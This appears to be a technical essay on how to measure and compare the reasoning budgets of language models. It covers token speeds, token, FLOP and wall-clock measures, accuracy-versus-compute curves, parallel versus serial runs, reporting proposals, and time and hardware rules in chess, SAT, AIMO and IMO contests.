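In the tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on math problems on a single NVIDIA A100 chip, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored its solutions. Beam search was the most accurate method but used far more tokens and time. When there was no penalty for tokens and only a small one for time, the program often chose beam search and reached nearly 50% accuracy in about 40 seconds per question. As either penalty rose, the program moved most questions to methods that used less of both. Results from a small model on one chip are weak evidence of how large these effects would be in a large data center, but they show that the best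 method can depend on whether the user is short of money or time.

### Speeds of current models

In 2024, 50 tokens a second was a reasonable estimate of how fast a leading model could write in one thread. By late 2026, that was still close to the standard speed of some models but far below the speed of the fastest services. The French technology site Begeek reported in *OpenAI passe la vitesse max avec Ultrafast pour GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) that a new mode raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its usual speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 103 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic also sells a Fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

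GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode runs on chips from Cerebras, as *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) describes on the company's own website. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has its memory beside its arithmetic units, which greatly shortens the time needed to fetch weights. The technique predates the current models. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* cites a 2025 demonstration in which Cerebras chips ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at 1,500 tokens a second. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in October that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet aim for up to 3,000 tokens a second by combining these chips with ordinary ones.

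Ordinary chips can also run fast modes. Writing for NVIDIA, Harris (2026) says in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the fast version of GPT-6 Astra generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard version on the company's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Harris credits software improvements but does not give the speed in tokens per second. Some models are fast by design. Inception Labs' Mercury 2, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them strictly in order, was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, at 939 tokens per second.

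| Model or service | Tokens a second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 5.1 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 103 | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Fast mode | up to about 258 | 1.1 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | 22 minutes |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 18 minutes |
| Gimlet and Cerebras, goal | up to 3,000 | 5.6 minutes |

The times hold only if the model writes at full speed without stopping, and the "up to" figures are the sellers' best cases. In four hours, one thread of GPT-5.6 Sol could write about 780,000 tokens at its standard speed or 10.8 million in its fast mode. If a developer reports only hours, an outsider who knows the model and the number of threads but not the mode may therefore misjudge the token count by a factor of 14.

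### Why a token is not a fixed unit of work

A token count depends first on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests a vocabulary so large that a model could write a whole program in a handful of tokens. The differences among existing models are smaller. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages five, the first needs 25% more tokens for the same proof.

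Models also differ in how many tokens they use to solve the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks and scored two points higher. The cost per task was about the same, because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra. A curve of Sol's accuracy against tokens would therefore be misleading about Astra's accuracy at the same token count.

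The amount of arithmetic per token varies even more. Many large models divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that recent designs of this kind cut the arithmetic on weights by a factor of 10 to 20 but do not reduce the computation needed for attention. Two models of the same total size can therefore need very different amounts of computation per token, and a customer cannot tell from the text which kind of model produced it.

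Faster ways of generating text also make the token count a less accurate measure of sequential steps. In speculative decoding, a predictor that needs little computation guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. Since fetching the weights takes most of the time, checking five tokens takes little longer than writing one. Zhao and colleagues found that even a very simple predictor, which looked for repeated phrases, consistently shortened the wait for an answer.

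Hu, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding Using Jacobi Forcing*, trained a model to do the guessing itself. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in each pass until the tokens stop changing. On coding tests, the model accepted up to 4.5 times as many tokens per pass as ordinary generation and finished nearly four times as fast, with a small loss of quality. The method takes less time but uses more FLOP per finished token, because it computes guesses that it later discards. A chain of a million tokens might take about 250,000 sequential passes. Like padding and repetition, this is a reason to treat the longest chain as only an upper limit on the sequential work.

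Counting only the visible text also leaves out hidden reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 took 232 seconds to begin its visible answer. If it generated 103 tokens a second for most of that time, it produced about 24,000 reasoning tokens first. On the firm's main tests, which include long tasks with tools, the model took 44 minutes per task.

FLOP counts have a similar ambiguity, because the work in one operation depends on the precision of the numbers. A B200 can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. Lower precision also means fewer bytes to fetch. When Kubwimana and Huang stored their models' weights in 4 bits instead of 16, answers arrived roughly two to five times as fast, partly because the models also wrote fewer tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.6% to 6% of its earlier value. The formula of 2 FLOP per parameter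 gives the same count at every precision, so readers cannot convert a FLOP count into chip time unless the developer also states the precision.

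## Experiments: how accuracy curves change with the measure

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a plot of AIME accuracy with no numbers or unit on the horizontal axis. Readers could see that more thinking helped, but not how much more was needed or whether OpenAI had measured it in seconds, tokens or FLOP.

In the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objected that the plot did not show whether o1 was better than brute force. In an earlier experiment, researchers let ordinary models attempt each problem up to thousands of times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved also rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, at least between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but OpenAI had not released enough data to tell.

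A later plot compared o1 with OpenAI's next model, o3, on ARC Prize's puzzles, and it did have a unit, dollars per task. But the cheaper of o3's two settings used more than ten times as much computation as o1's low setting, and the more expensive one used more than a thousand times as much. The plot had no point where both models used the same amount, so Ord could not tell how much of o3's higher score came from a better model and how much from more computation. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles.

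### The same thinking on different axes

Even when the axis has a unit, the choice of unit affects how much more reasoning appears to use than an immediate answer. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a model chose among at most six options, either immediately or after reasoning with a budget of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Reasoning multiplied the FLOP per decision by only 2.3 to 4.4, because the model had to read the question in either case. It multiplied the price by 6.5 to 15, with written tokens priced at five times the rate of read tokens. The number of sequential passes rose from 2 to between 713 and 1,824. The two ways of answering would therefore be less than a factor of five apart on a FLOP axis, but several hundred times apart on an axis of sequential passes.

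Changing the measure can also change how models rank. *OckBench* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 200 math problems, ranging from grade-school word problems to the AIME. With thinking switched on, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 solved almost the same share of the problems. The table shows their measured accuracy and average tokens per problem. The other columns are rough estimates for one thread on a B200, based on the formulas given earlier and the models' published dimensions.

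| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | FLOP, weights only | FLOP with attention | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 8,190 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 29 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 20,440 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 45 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 24,025 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 29 seconds |

The largest model generates the fewest tokens and the smallest generates the most, almost three times as many. The smallest model uses the fewest floating-point operations if only those on the weights are counted, because each of its tokens takes so little work. The largest model uses the fewest once attention is included, because attending to the small model's long texts takes many operations. The two models take about the same time in seconds. Du and colleagues conclude from the token counts that small models can be inefficient compared with bigger ones. This is true for tokens,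 but otherwise it depends on the measure.

On commercial services, response time also depends on the provider's hardware and load. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models, most of them with about 2,000 calls each. In its tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B used about 870 tokens per call, probably including the prompt, and had a median response time of 1.3 seconds, while DeepSeek V3 used about 500 tokens and took 3.3 seconds. DeepSeek V3 would therefore appear to need less thinking time than Qwen3-32B in a plot against tokens, but more than twice as much in a plot against seconds.

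### Equal token budgets and unequal effort

Models write very different amounts in answer to the same question. On Du and colleagues' problems, GPT-4o averaged 495 tokens and solved 35%, GPT-5 averaged 2,336 and solved 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5,198 and solved 68%. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, GPT-5 would finish most of its answers, while Qwen3-4B would typically have to stop about a fifth of the way through. These gaps are probably larger than on a typical exam, because Du and colleagues picked the problems on which token counts varied most between models.

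*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, found similar gaps without selecting problems in this way. In early 2025 the team tested nine models on eight kinds of task, including math, science questions, calendar planning and mazes. On the 2025 AIME, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59% of the problems and DeepSeek's R1 solved 56%, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. A single run gives a noisy estimate of how many tokens a problem requires, because the same model could use very different numbers of tokens when it answered the same question five times, even if all five answers were correct.

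Token counts differ between models partly because companies count tokens differently. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) sent identical questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the input counts still differed because the companies use different tokenizers and may add their own formatting. Most of the fivefold gap between R1 and Claude must have other causes, such as how often a model rechecks a step or starts over. Training shapes these behaviors, so the same token limit is much tighter for one model than for another. Equal budgets are still useful for comparing what models achieve with a fixed number of tokens, but they do not give two models an equal chance to finish.

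### Accuracy against FLOP

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) puts FLOP on the horizontal axis. The study tested 19 open models, from one billion to tens of billions of parameters, on five sets of questions: grade-school math, MATH500, the 2025 AIME, the February 2025 Harvard-MIT math tournament, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model gave one answer per question and could write until it filled its context window. The FLOP estimate included attention, whose share of the total rose from about 2% at 512 tokens to over half at 32,000 in models such as Llama-3-8B. An estimate based only on the weights would therefore have placed the longest answers much too far to the left.

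On this axis the best results for a given amount of computation mostly came from models that use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. It solved 83% of the AIME problems, compared with 27% for Google's Gemma 3, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. A token axis would hide this advantage. (Gemma 3 had no special training in long reasoning, so the difference in accuracy isn't due to the design alone.)

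Prucs and colleagues also report that accuracy rises quickly with FLOP up to a "knee" and then flattens. The knee came below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on the easier tests and at a higher count on the harder ones. But most of their points are different models, each tested at one budget, so the knee describes the range of models available in 2025 and doesn't show where any one of them would stop improving.

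The study does give a short accuracy curve for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers tested separately at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its score on the AIME rose from 43% to 57% to 80%, while its score on grade-school math rose from 92% at the low setting to 93% at the other two.

More thinking does not always go with better answers. In 97% of the models that Prucs and colleagues tested, wrong answers used more computation on average than correct ones. Balachandran and colleagues also found that models wrote more and scored lower as problems became harder. This is probably because difficult problems lead to both long and wrong answers. If researchers sorted a model's answers by length, they could get an accuracy curve that falls even for a model that benefits from a larger budget. To measure the effect of extra thinking, they have to change the budget on the same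 problems.

### Accuracy against machine time

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* plots accuracy against estimated seconds for four ways of using more computation. The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which Meta released in 2024 and had not specially trained for long reasoning. It answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single step-by-step answer.

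In self-consistency, the model answers several times independently and a program takes the most common answer. In self-refinement, the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. In a debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. In a mixture of agents, the copies are arranged in layers, and each copy reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. One last copy then writes the final answer. Self-refinement did worse than a single answer, despite the extra computation. The table gives the best result for each of the other methods.

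| Method | Accuracy | Answers written | Rounds that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency, 10 answers | 68.7% | 10 | 1 |
| Debate, 4 copies and 2 rounds | 70.0% | 8 | 2 |
| Mixture of agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% | 16 | 4 |

The study favors the mixture of agents overall, but recommends self-consistency when the budget is less than about three times what a single answer needs. Its seconds measure machine time, which is close to agent-hours, rather than how long a user would wait. The formula adds up the work for all the tokens, including those that could be processed at the same time on different machines. Ten independent answers therefore count as about ten times as long as one, although with enough machines they could all arrive together.

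The order would be different if accuracy were plotted against waiting time. If all answers took equally long and machines were plentiful, self-consistency would reach 68.7% in the time of one answer, while the mixture of agents would need four times as long to score 2.7 points higher. The accuracy figures are uncertain by about three points either way, so the small gaps between methods are less reliable than the broader pattern.

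The study also found that extra computation could not make up for a small model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed below 53% with every method, even when it used more computation than the 70-billion-parameter model needed to reach 64.3%. Prucs and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since some of their small models matched ones with over 30 billion parameters with less computation. Much of the disagreement probably arises because those small models were trained in long reasoning and Llama 3.1 was not.

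### One long chain or many short ones

To separate the effects of total work and chain length, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared one long run with two, five or ten shorter runs that together had the same total number of tokens, counting both input and output. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the model summarized its earlier work and continued.

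The tests included FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems with answers a program can check; Humanity's Last Exam, with expert questions from many fields; HealthBench, on medical advice; and two programming tests. In either arrangement, a problem counted as solved if any answer submitted along the way was right. (HealthBench has no single right answer, so an answer counted if it scored above the median.)

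| Test | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Total at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |

Splitting the budget across ten runs helped a lot on the two sets of questions that need no tools. On the other three, where models ran programs and built on the results, ten runs matched a single run only near the largest budget, because at smaller budgets each of the ten was too short to get far enough. This fits the theory that short attempts cannot replace a chain of steps the problem requires, although these tests cannot measure how long that chain is.

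The FrontierMath result looks quite different when plotted against wall-clock time. At ten million tokens, the long run and the ten short ones score about the same, so their points nearly coincide on a token axis. If the ten short runs start together, they finish in roughly a tenth of the time. A wall-clock axis would therefore make the parallel method look ten times as efficient, without showing that it needed ten threads.

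On all five tests, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run. The test included only 12 of the set's problems, so this is weak evidence for mathematics in particular. But if the trend has continued, curves from parallel attempts by older models will be little help in predicting what a current model gains from a long chain.

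Other experiments count calls to a model, but the same number of calls can take different amounts of computation and time. When attempts are made in sequence, each later call also has to process feedback, and it can't start until the earlier call has ended. Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent attempts, or up to 32 attempts in sequence with feedback on each failure. Independent attempts were more efficient on the AIME, while attempts in sequence were more efficient on finding the shortest route between a few cities. OpenAI's o1 gained more from attempts in sequence. The feedback came from a critic with access to the correct answer, which a mathematician working on an open problem would not have.

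Many parallel curves make a similar assumption, because they count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a program has to choose which answer to submit. Qwen3-30B-A3B answered each of 120 competition problems 80 times. On average, a single answer was right 76% of the time, and at least one of the 80 was right on 92% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer gave 78%. Choosing the answer from the attempt in which the model had assigned the highest average probability to its own tokens gave 66%, worse than a single attempt. The same 80 attempts can thus produce a curve that climbs steeply, barely rises or falls, depending on how the evaluator picks an answer.

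### Extending a curve from minutes to hours

The earlier forecast for a four-hour run extended a curve measured up to six minutes by a factor of 40. Such a forecast can at least start from the measured slope if the conditions stay the same, but the experiments show how much can go wrong if they change.

An accuracy curve measured on one model can't be applied to another, because curves differ between models in slope and in where they level off. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study stopped improving earlier than the later ones, which generally kept improving at larger budgets. A new model that scores higher at six minutes may also have a different slope, so shifting the old curve upward is not enough to predict its accuracy at other budgets.

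The method also has to be the same, including the tools, the way of choosing an answer, the handling of full context windows and the number of answers the model may submit. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, letting a model submit more than one answer raised its score by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told that an answer was wrong and 9 when it wasn't. If the model had no feedback in the minute-long runs but could check its proofs with a program during the long run, the old curve would probably underestimate the long run's score.

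The mix of serial and parallel work must also stay the same, or the curve must show both. A curve measured on single threads can apply to one thread running 40 times as long, but not to 40 threads running for six minutes each. Even the single thread may have to summarize its text repeatedly, which it never had to do in six minutes.

Finally, the problems have to be the same, or at least equally difficult in the same way. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 points on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, a factor of 625, added 0.3 points. The slope depends on both the model and the set of problems, so a curve from an exam with known answers is a poor guide to a single open problem, which may take a thousand times as much thinking as anything on the exam or may be beyond the model.

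An accuracy curve has to use the same measure, counted in the same way, along its whole length. To compare their budgets with other people's, McFadyen and colleagues converted a limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench into about 7.3 million tokens. That is over 600 tokens a second, far faster than most of these models wrote, because the count includes all the text that the model rereads after each step. Someone who mistook the figure for output tokens would plot the run much too far to the right on a curve of accuracy against output tokens.

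### Why the line may bend

Ord plotted data from the research group Epoch AI on difficult competition problems and found that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose linearly with the logarithm of its output tokens. Such lines are common, but they must end when accuracy reaches 100% and can flatten much earlier.

Independent attempts show how a straight line can arise and why it ends. If problem $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of success in each attempt, then the expected share of $N$ problems solved after $n$ attempts each is

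$$A(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

Each problem goes from usually unsolved to usually solved as $n$ passes $1/p_i$. For example, a set of 100 problems might have five groups of 20, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and zero. The expected results are as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved | Straight line through the first three points |
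|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 55 |
| 10,000 | 73 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 115 |

Up to a thousand attempts the line is almost perfectly straight, because the model solves another group of 20 problems with each tenfold increase. A reader could not tell from those points that the groups will run out. The slope depends on how difficulty is spread across the problems, so the same model would produce a different line on a different exam. Accuracy can rise similarly with the length of a single chain if some problems need a thousand tokens, others ten thousand and others a hundred thousand.

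Accuracy may also level off in long chains because the model fills its context, loses details when it summarizes, or keeps returning to the same idea. The experiment can also end the run too early. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, 94% of FrontierMath runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and only 6% used up their tokens. The flat end of such a curve doesn't show whether a better method could have used the remaining budget. A curve may also become steeper if the model needs to do a minimum amount of work before it makes any progress, as the programming tests suggest for short runs.

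A forecast from minutes to hours is therefore safest when the largest measured budgets are close to the one being forecast. A curve that is still rising is good evidence that somewhat more thinking will help, but weak evidence of the exact gain from a 40-fold increase. It is weaker evidence still for a large group of agents, which multiplies total tokens by thousands.

### Proposals for reporting thinking budgets

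Three papers from 2026 propose rules that would make accuracy curves easier to compare. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over a wide range of budgets. They also recommend that evaluators state how many answers a model may submit, what feedback it gets and how the budget is divided between long runs and parallel ones. For comparisons between generations of models, they recommend using the same rules and budgets for each generation. Their own curves use total tokens.

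*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) proposes FLOP as the main axis instead, with separate entries for wall-clock time and for the computation used to generate text, judge partial solutions and check answers. It also recommends reporting the number of tokens per solved problem, which includes the tokens used on failures. This would address Willison's complaint about the $2,000 results, at least if the developer reported every problem it had tried. Developers of commercial models would usually have to supply the FLOP figure too.

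Hariri and colleagues want researchers to say whether extra work lengthened one chain of reasoning, produced additional complete answers, or went into choosing among partial ones. They accept any declared unit of work, but the total must include discarded attempts and the work of selecting an answer. They advise reporting waiting time separately instead of adding it to that total.

All three would record more than one number, but none specifically requires the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Wall-clock time is a poor substitute because it changes with the hardware. *LLM-as-Jev* avoids this problem by counting both FLOP and the passes that had to run one after another, which roughly correspond to work and depth in the theory of parallel computing. A developer could record both counts for a long run.

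## Contests that fix the clock or the hardware

Contest organizers have to decide which resources to make equal for all entrants. Contests for machines have fixed the time on the clock, the computer, the processor time, or some combination of these. Chess programmers were the first to face this choice.

### Equal clocks in computer chess

A chess clock measures only elapsed time. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, both sides had the same time limits, although Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips and examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. The world championship for chess programs mostly let entrants use any machine. In 2009 the organizers limited everyone to eight processor cores. They dropped the limit a year later and added a separate championship on identical computers.

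The best-known dispute about hardware began in December 2017, when DeepMind played its program AlphaZero against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. With one minute per move for each program, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected that the fixed time wasted his team's work on getting Stockfish to decide when to spend longer on a move. He also objected that Stockfish had too little memory for its 64 threads, and that AlphaZero ran on custom chips nobody could buy.

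DeepMind addressed some of these complaints in its 2018 paper in *Science*. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide among its moves, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 times as much memory for storing positions as before. AlphaZero won 155 games of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still had four of Google's TPU chips, which together could perform about 370 trillion simple operations a second, probably dozens of times as many as Stockfish's processors. But no single machine would have been fair to both programs, because TPUs suit the large multiplications in a neural network and Stockfish at that time could have made little use of them.

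David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated in *How Computers Play Chess* (1991) that doubling a computer's speed raises its Elo chess rating by 50 to 70 points. A player with that advantage should score about 57% to 60%, counting draws as half. AlphaZero scored 57% in the 1,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. By the 1991 estimate, Stockfish could have made this up with roughly one doubling of its time.

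DeepMind tested this by giving AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's time, and AlphaZero at least matched Stockfish. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so AlphaZero lost at most about 16 rating points each time its time was halved. The 1991 rule came from much weaker programs, and strong programs draw most of their games, which narrows the rating differences between them. As with accuracy curves, a slope measured on one generation of programs may be badly wrong for the next.

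Programmers can also limit each program to a fixed number of positions per move instead of a fixed time. A single-threaded program will then usually choose the same moves on a slow computer as on a fast one, which makes the test easy to repeat. But this method favors programs that do more work on each position. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so with equal numbers of positions AlphaZero would have had about a thousand times as long per move. Counting positions, like counting tokens, therefore works well for comparing two versions of one program but poorly for comparing programs of different designs.

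### Processor time and wall-clock time in automated reasoning

Theorem provers and SAT solvers are programs that search for proofs or solutions by logical rules. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Contests for these programs usually run all entries on the organizers' computers, which removes the dispute over hardware but leaves a choice between wall-clock time and processor time. Processor time adds up the time used on every core, so it resembles agent-hours. A solver with four threads that finishes in 100 seconds may use 400 seconds of processor time. A single-threaded solver that needs 300 seconds would lose to it on wall-clock time but beat it on processor time.

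The organizers of the 2011 SAT competition ranked solvers separately by processor time and by wall-clock time. They wanted the processor-time ranking to reward solvers that used resources efficiently, and the wall-clock ranking to reward those that used every available core to answer quickly. Later competitions have mostly put the two kinds of solver in separate tracks. The table shows the limits for each problem in 2020. The last column gives the time limit multiplied by the number of cores.

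| Track | Wall-clock limit | Cores | Most processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, one thread | 5,000 seconds | 1 | 1.4 hours |
| Parallel, one machine | 5,000 seconds | 64 | 89 hours |
| Cloud, 100 machines | 1,000 seconds | 1,600 | 444 hours |

The cloud track had the shortest time limit but allowed 320 times as much processor time as the main track. If the organizers had ranked all three tracks together by wall-clock time, a solver could have gained places by running on more machines. Parallel solvers are also harder to time, because the order in which their threads receive partial results from each other can change from run to run. The same solver may therefore take quite different times on the same problem.

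In recent contests, CASC, the yearly contest for theorem provers, has limited the wall-clock time for each problem but not the processor time, so a prover benefits from using all the cores of its machine. Many use them to try several search strategies at once and stop when one succeeds. The results also list each prover's "core usage", the average ratio of processor time to wall-clock time on the problems it solved, so readers can see which provers won by working in parallel. The organizers can report this ratio because they control the machine and can measure both times.

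### One machine and five hours for everyone

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a series of contests funded by the trading firm XTX Markets, applies the same principle to language models. Entrants submit a program, which the contest website Kaggle runs on its own hardware. In the second round, each submission had five hours for a set of 50 problems, according to *Math Test?*, an account by NVIDIA, whose team won. Each submission ran on four of NVIDIA's small L4 chips.

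The third round again had 50 problems and a five-hour limit, but it replaced the four L4 chips with one H100, which reads a model's weights from memory nearly three times as fast as the four L4s together. Although both rounds allowed five hours, their scores are therefore hard to compare, even apart from differences in the problems.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an entry to the third round. The program ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. It reserved 17,100 of the 18,000 seconds for solving, an average of 342 seconds per problem. Eight threads attempted each problem at the same time, each with its own tools for running code. Once four threads reached the same answer, the program stopped working on that problem, which saved time for harder ones. Otherwise it chose an answer by a vote that gave more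 weight to confident answers.

Eight threads running for 342 seconds make 46 agent-minutes. Each thread had a context window of 65,536 tokens, but to fill it in 342 seconds the thread would have had to generate about 190 tokens a second. On most problems, the time limit was probably reached before the context window was full.

The rules let entrants decide how to divide the time. They can run more threads for a shorter time or fewer for longer, and choose a small model that generates tokens quickly or a large one that generates them slowly. Fixed hardware and a fixed clock cap the total arithmetic and memory traffic, so the contest measures how well each team uses the same machine. It does not compare models at equal numbers of tokens, and it gives little evidence of what any of them could do with more time.

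The organizers separately tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on the second-round problems, outside the contest and with a large computing budget. It solved 47 of the 50, while the winning entry had solved 34. Because o3 was a better model and also used more computation, the gap doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's own comparison of o1 and o3 has the same limitation. In the third round, an open model could reach 47 if a problem counted as solved when any of 20 attempts was right, but no entrant reached 47 under the contest rules. A larger budget would have helped only if the program could also have identified the right answer among its attempts.

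AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest in June that restricts the models instead. Entrants may build only on three families of fully open models, and experts grade their proofs for six problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Limiting the choice of base model reduces one of the largest differences between entries, one that time limits and shared hardware cannot reduce.

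### AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO gives students a strict limit of four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two days. AI companies have followed this limit to very different degrees.

DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, according to a DeepMind statement that Willison quotes. Students get 4.5 hours for three problems, so three days is 16 times as long. AlphaProof spent part of its time training on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, so its hours included learning as well as search.

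At the 2025 IMO, DeepMind and OpenAI both kept to the students' two sessions, and each scored 35 points. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model worked without tools or the internet and that three former medalists graded its proofs. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that only Google had entered officially. DeepMind was among the first companies whose results the IMO's graders certified (Google DeepMind, 2025).

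Both companies had the same time limit, but outsiders don't know how much computation their models did in that time. DeepMind's model, a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think, considered several possible solutions in parallel, according to heise's *OpenAI and Google win gold at the Math Olympics*. DeepMind had also given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Brown, whose team had also scaled up parallel computing, called Google's approach "a bit different" in a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Neither company published how many parallel threads its model used.

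The Decoder article *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked OpenAI what each problem had cost and that the company did not disclose it. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organizers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used. The graders certified the proofs but not the budget or the method.

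In 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their proofs within a time limit, but it does not give the limit. According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), Xiaohongshu's result came from a special version of its model inside a larger program, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. OpenAI's 2025 model had no tools, so the difference between its score and Xiaohongshu's reflects different conditions as well as a year of progress.

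*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), by a team working with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, gives tokens and chip time as well as hours. When the time ran out, the system's proofs were worth 30 points, one more than the gold-medal threshold. Four problems received full marks, and the other two received one point each. The whole run generated about 2.31 billion tokens and used 4,800 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one graphics chip.

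Over nine hours of contest time, 4,800 GPU-hours would keep about 530 chips busy. A thread generating 50 tokens a second would produce 1.6 million tokens in nine hours, so the run's output equaled that of about 1,400 such threads. A single thread would have needed almost a year and a half to generate as much. The length of the longest chain can't be determined from these totals, but at that speed no chain within a single session could exceed 810,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the total.

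The system had found all six proofs it submitted after about 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours. The remaining computation, roughly 70% of the total, added nothing to the score. The search had stopped improving well before the limit of four and a half hours, so that figure overstates the time it needed. In further work outside the contest, the team used another 610 million tokens and 890 GPU-hours.

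*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* also plots the score against elapsed time on a logarithmic axis for a run lasting hours. Each day's three problems shared the same chips, so the curve is specific to that hardware.

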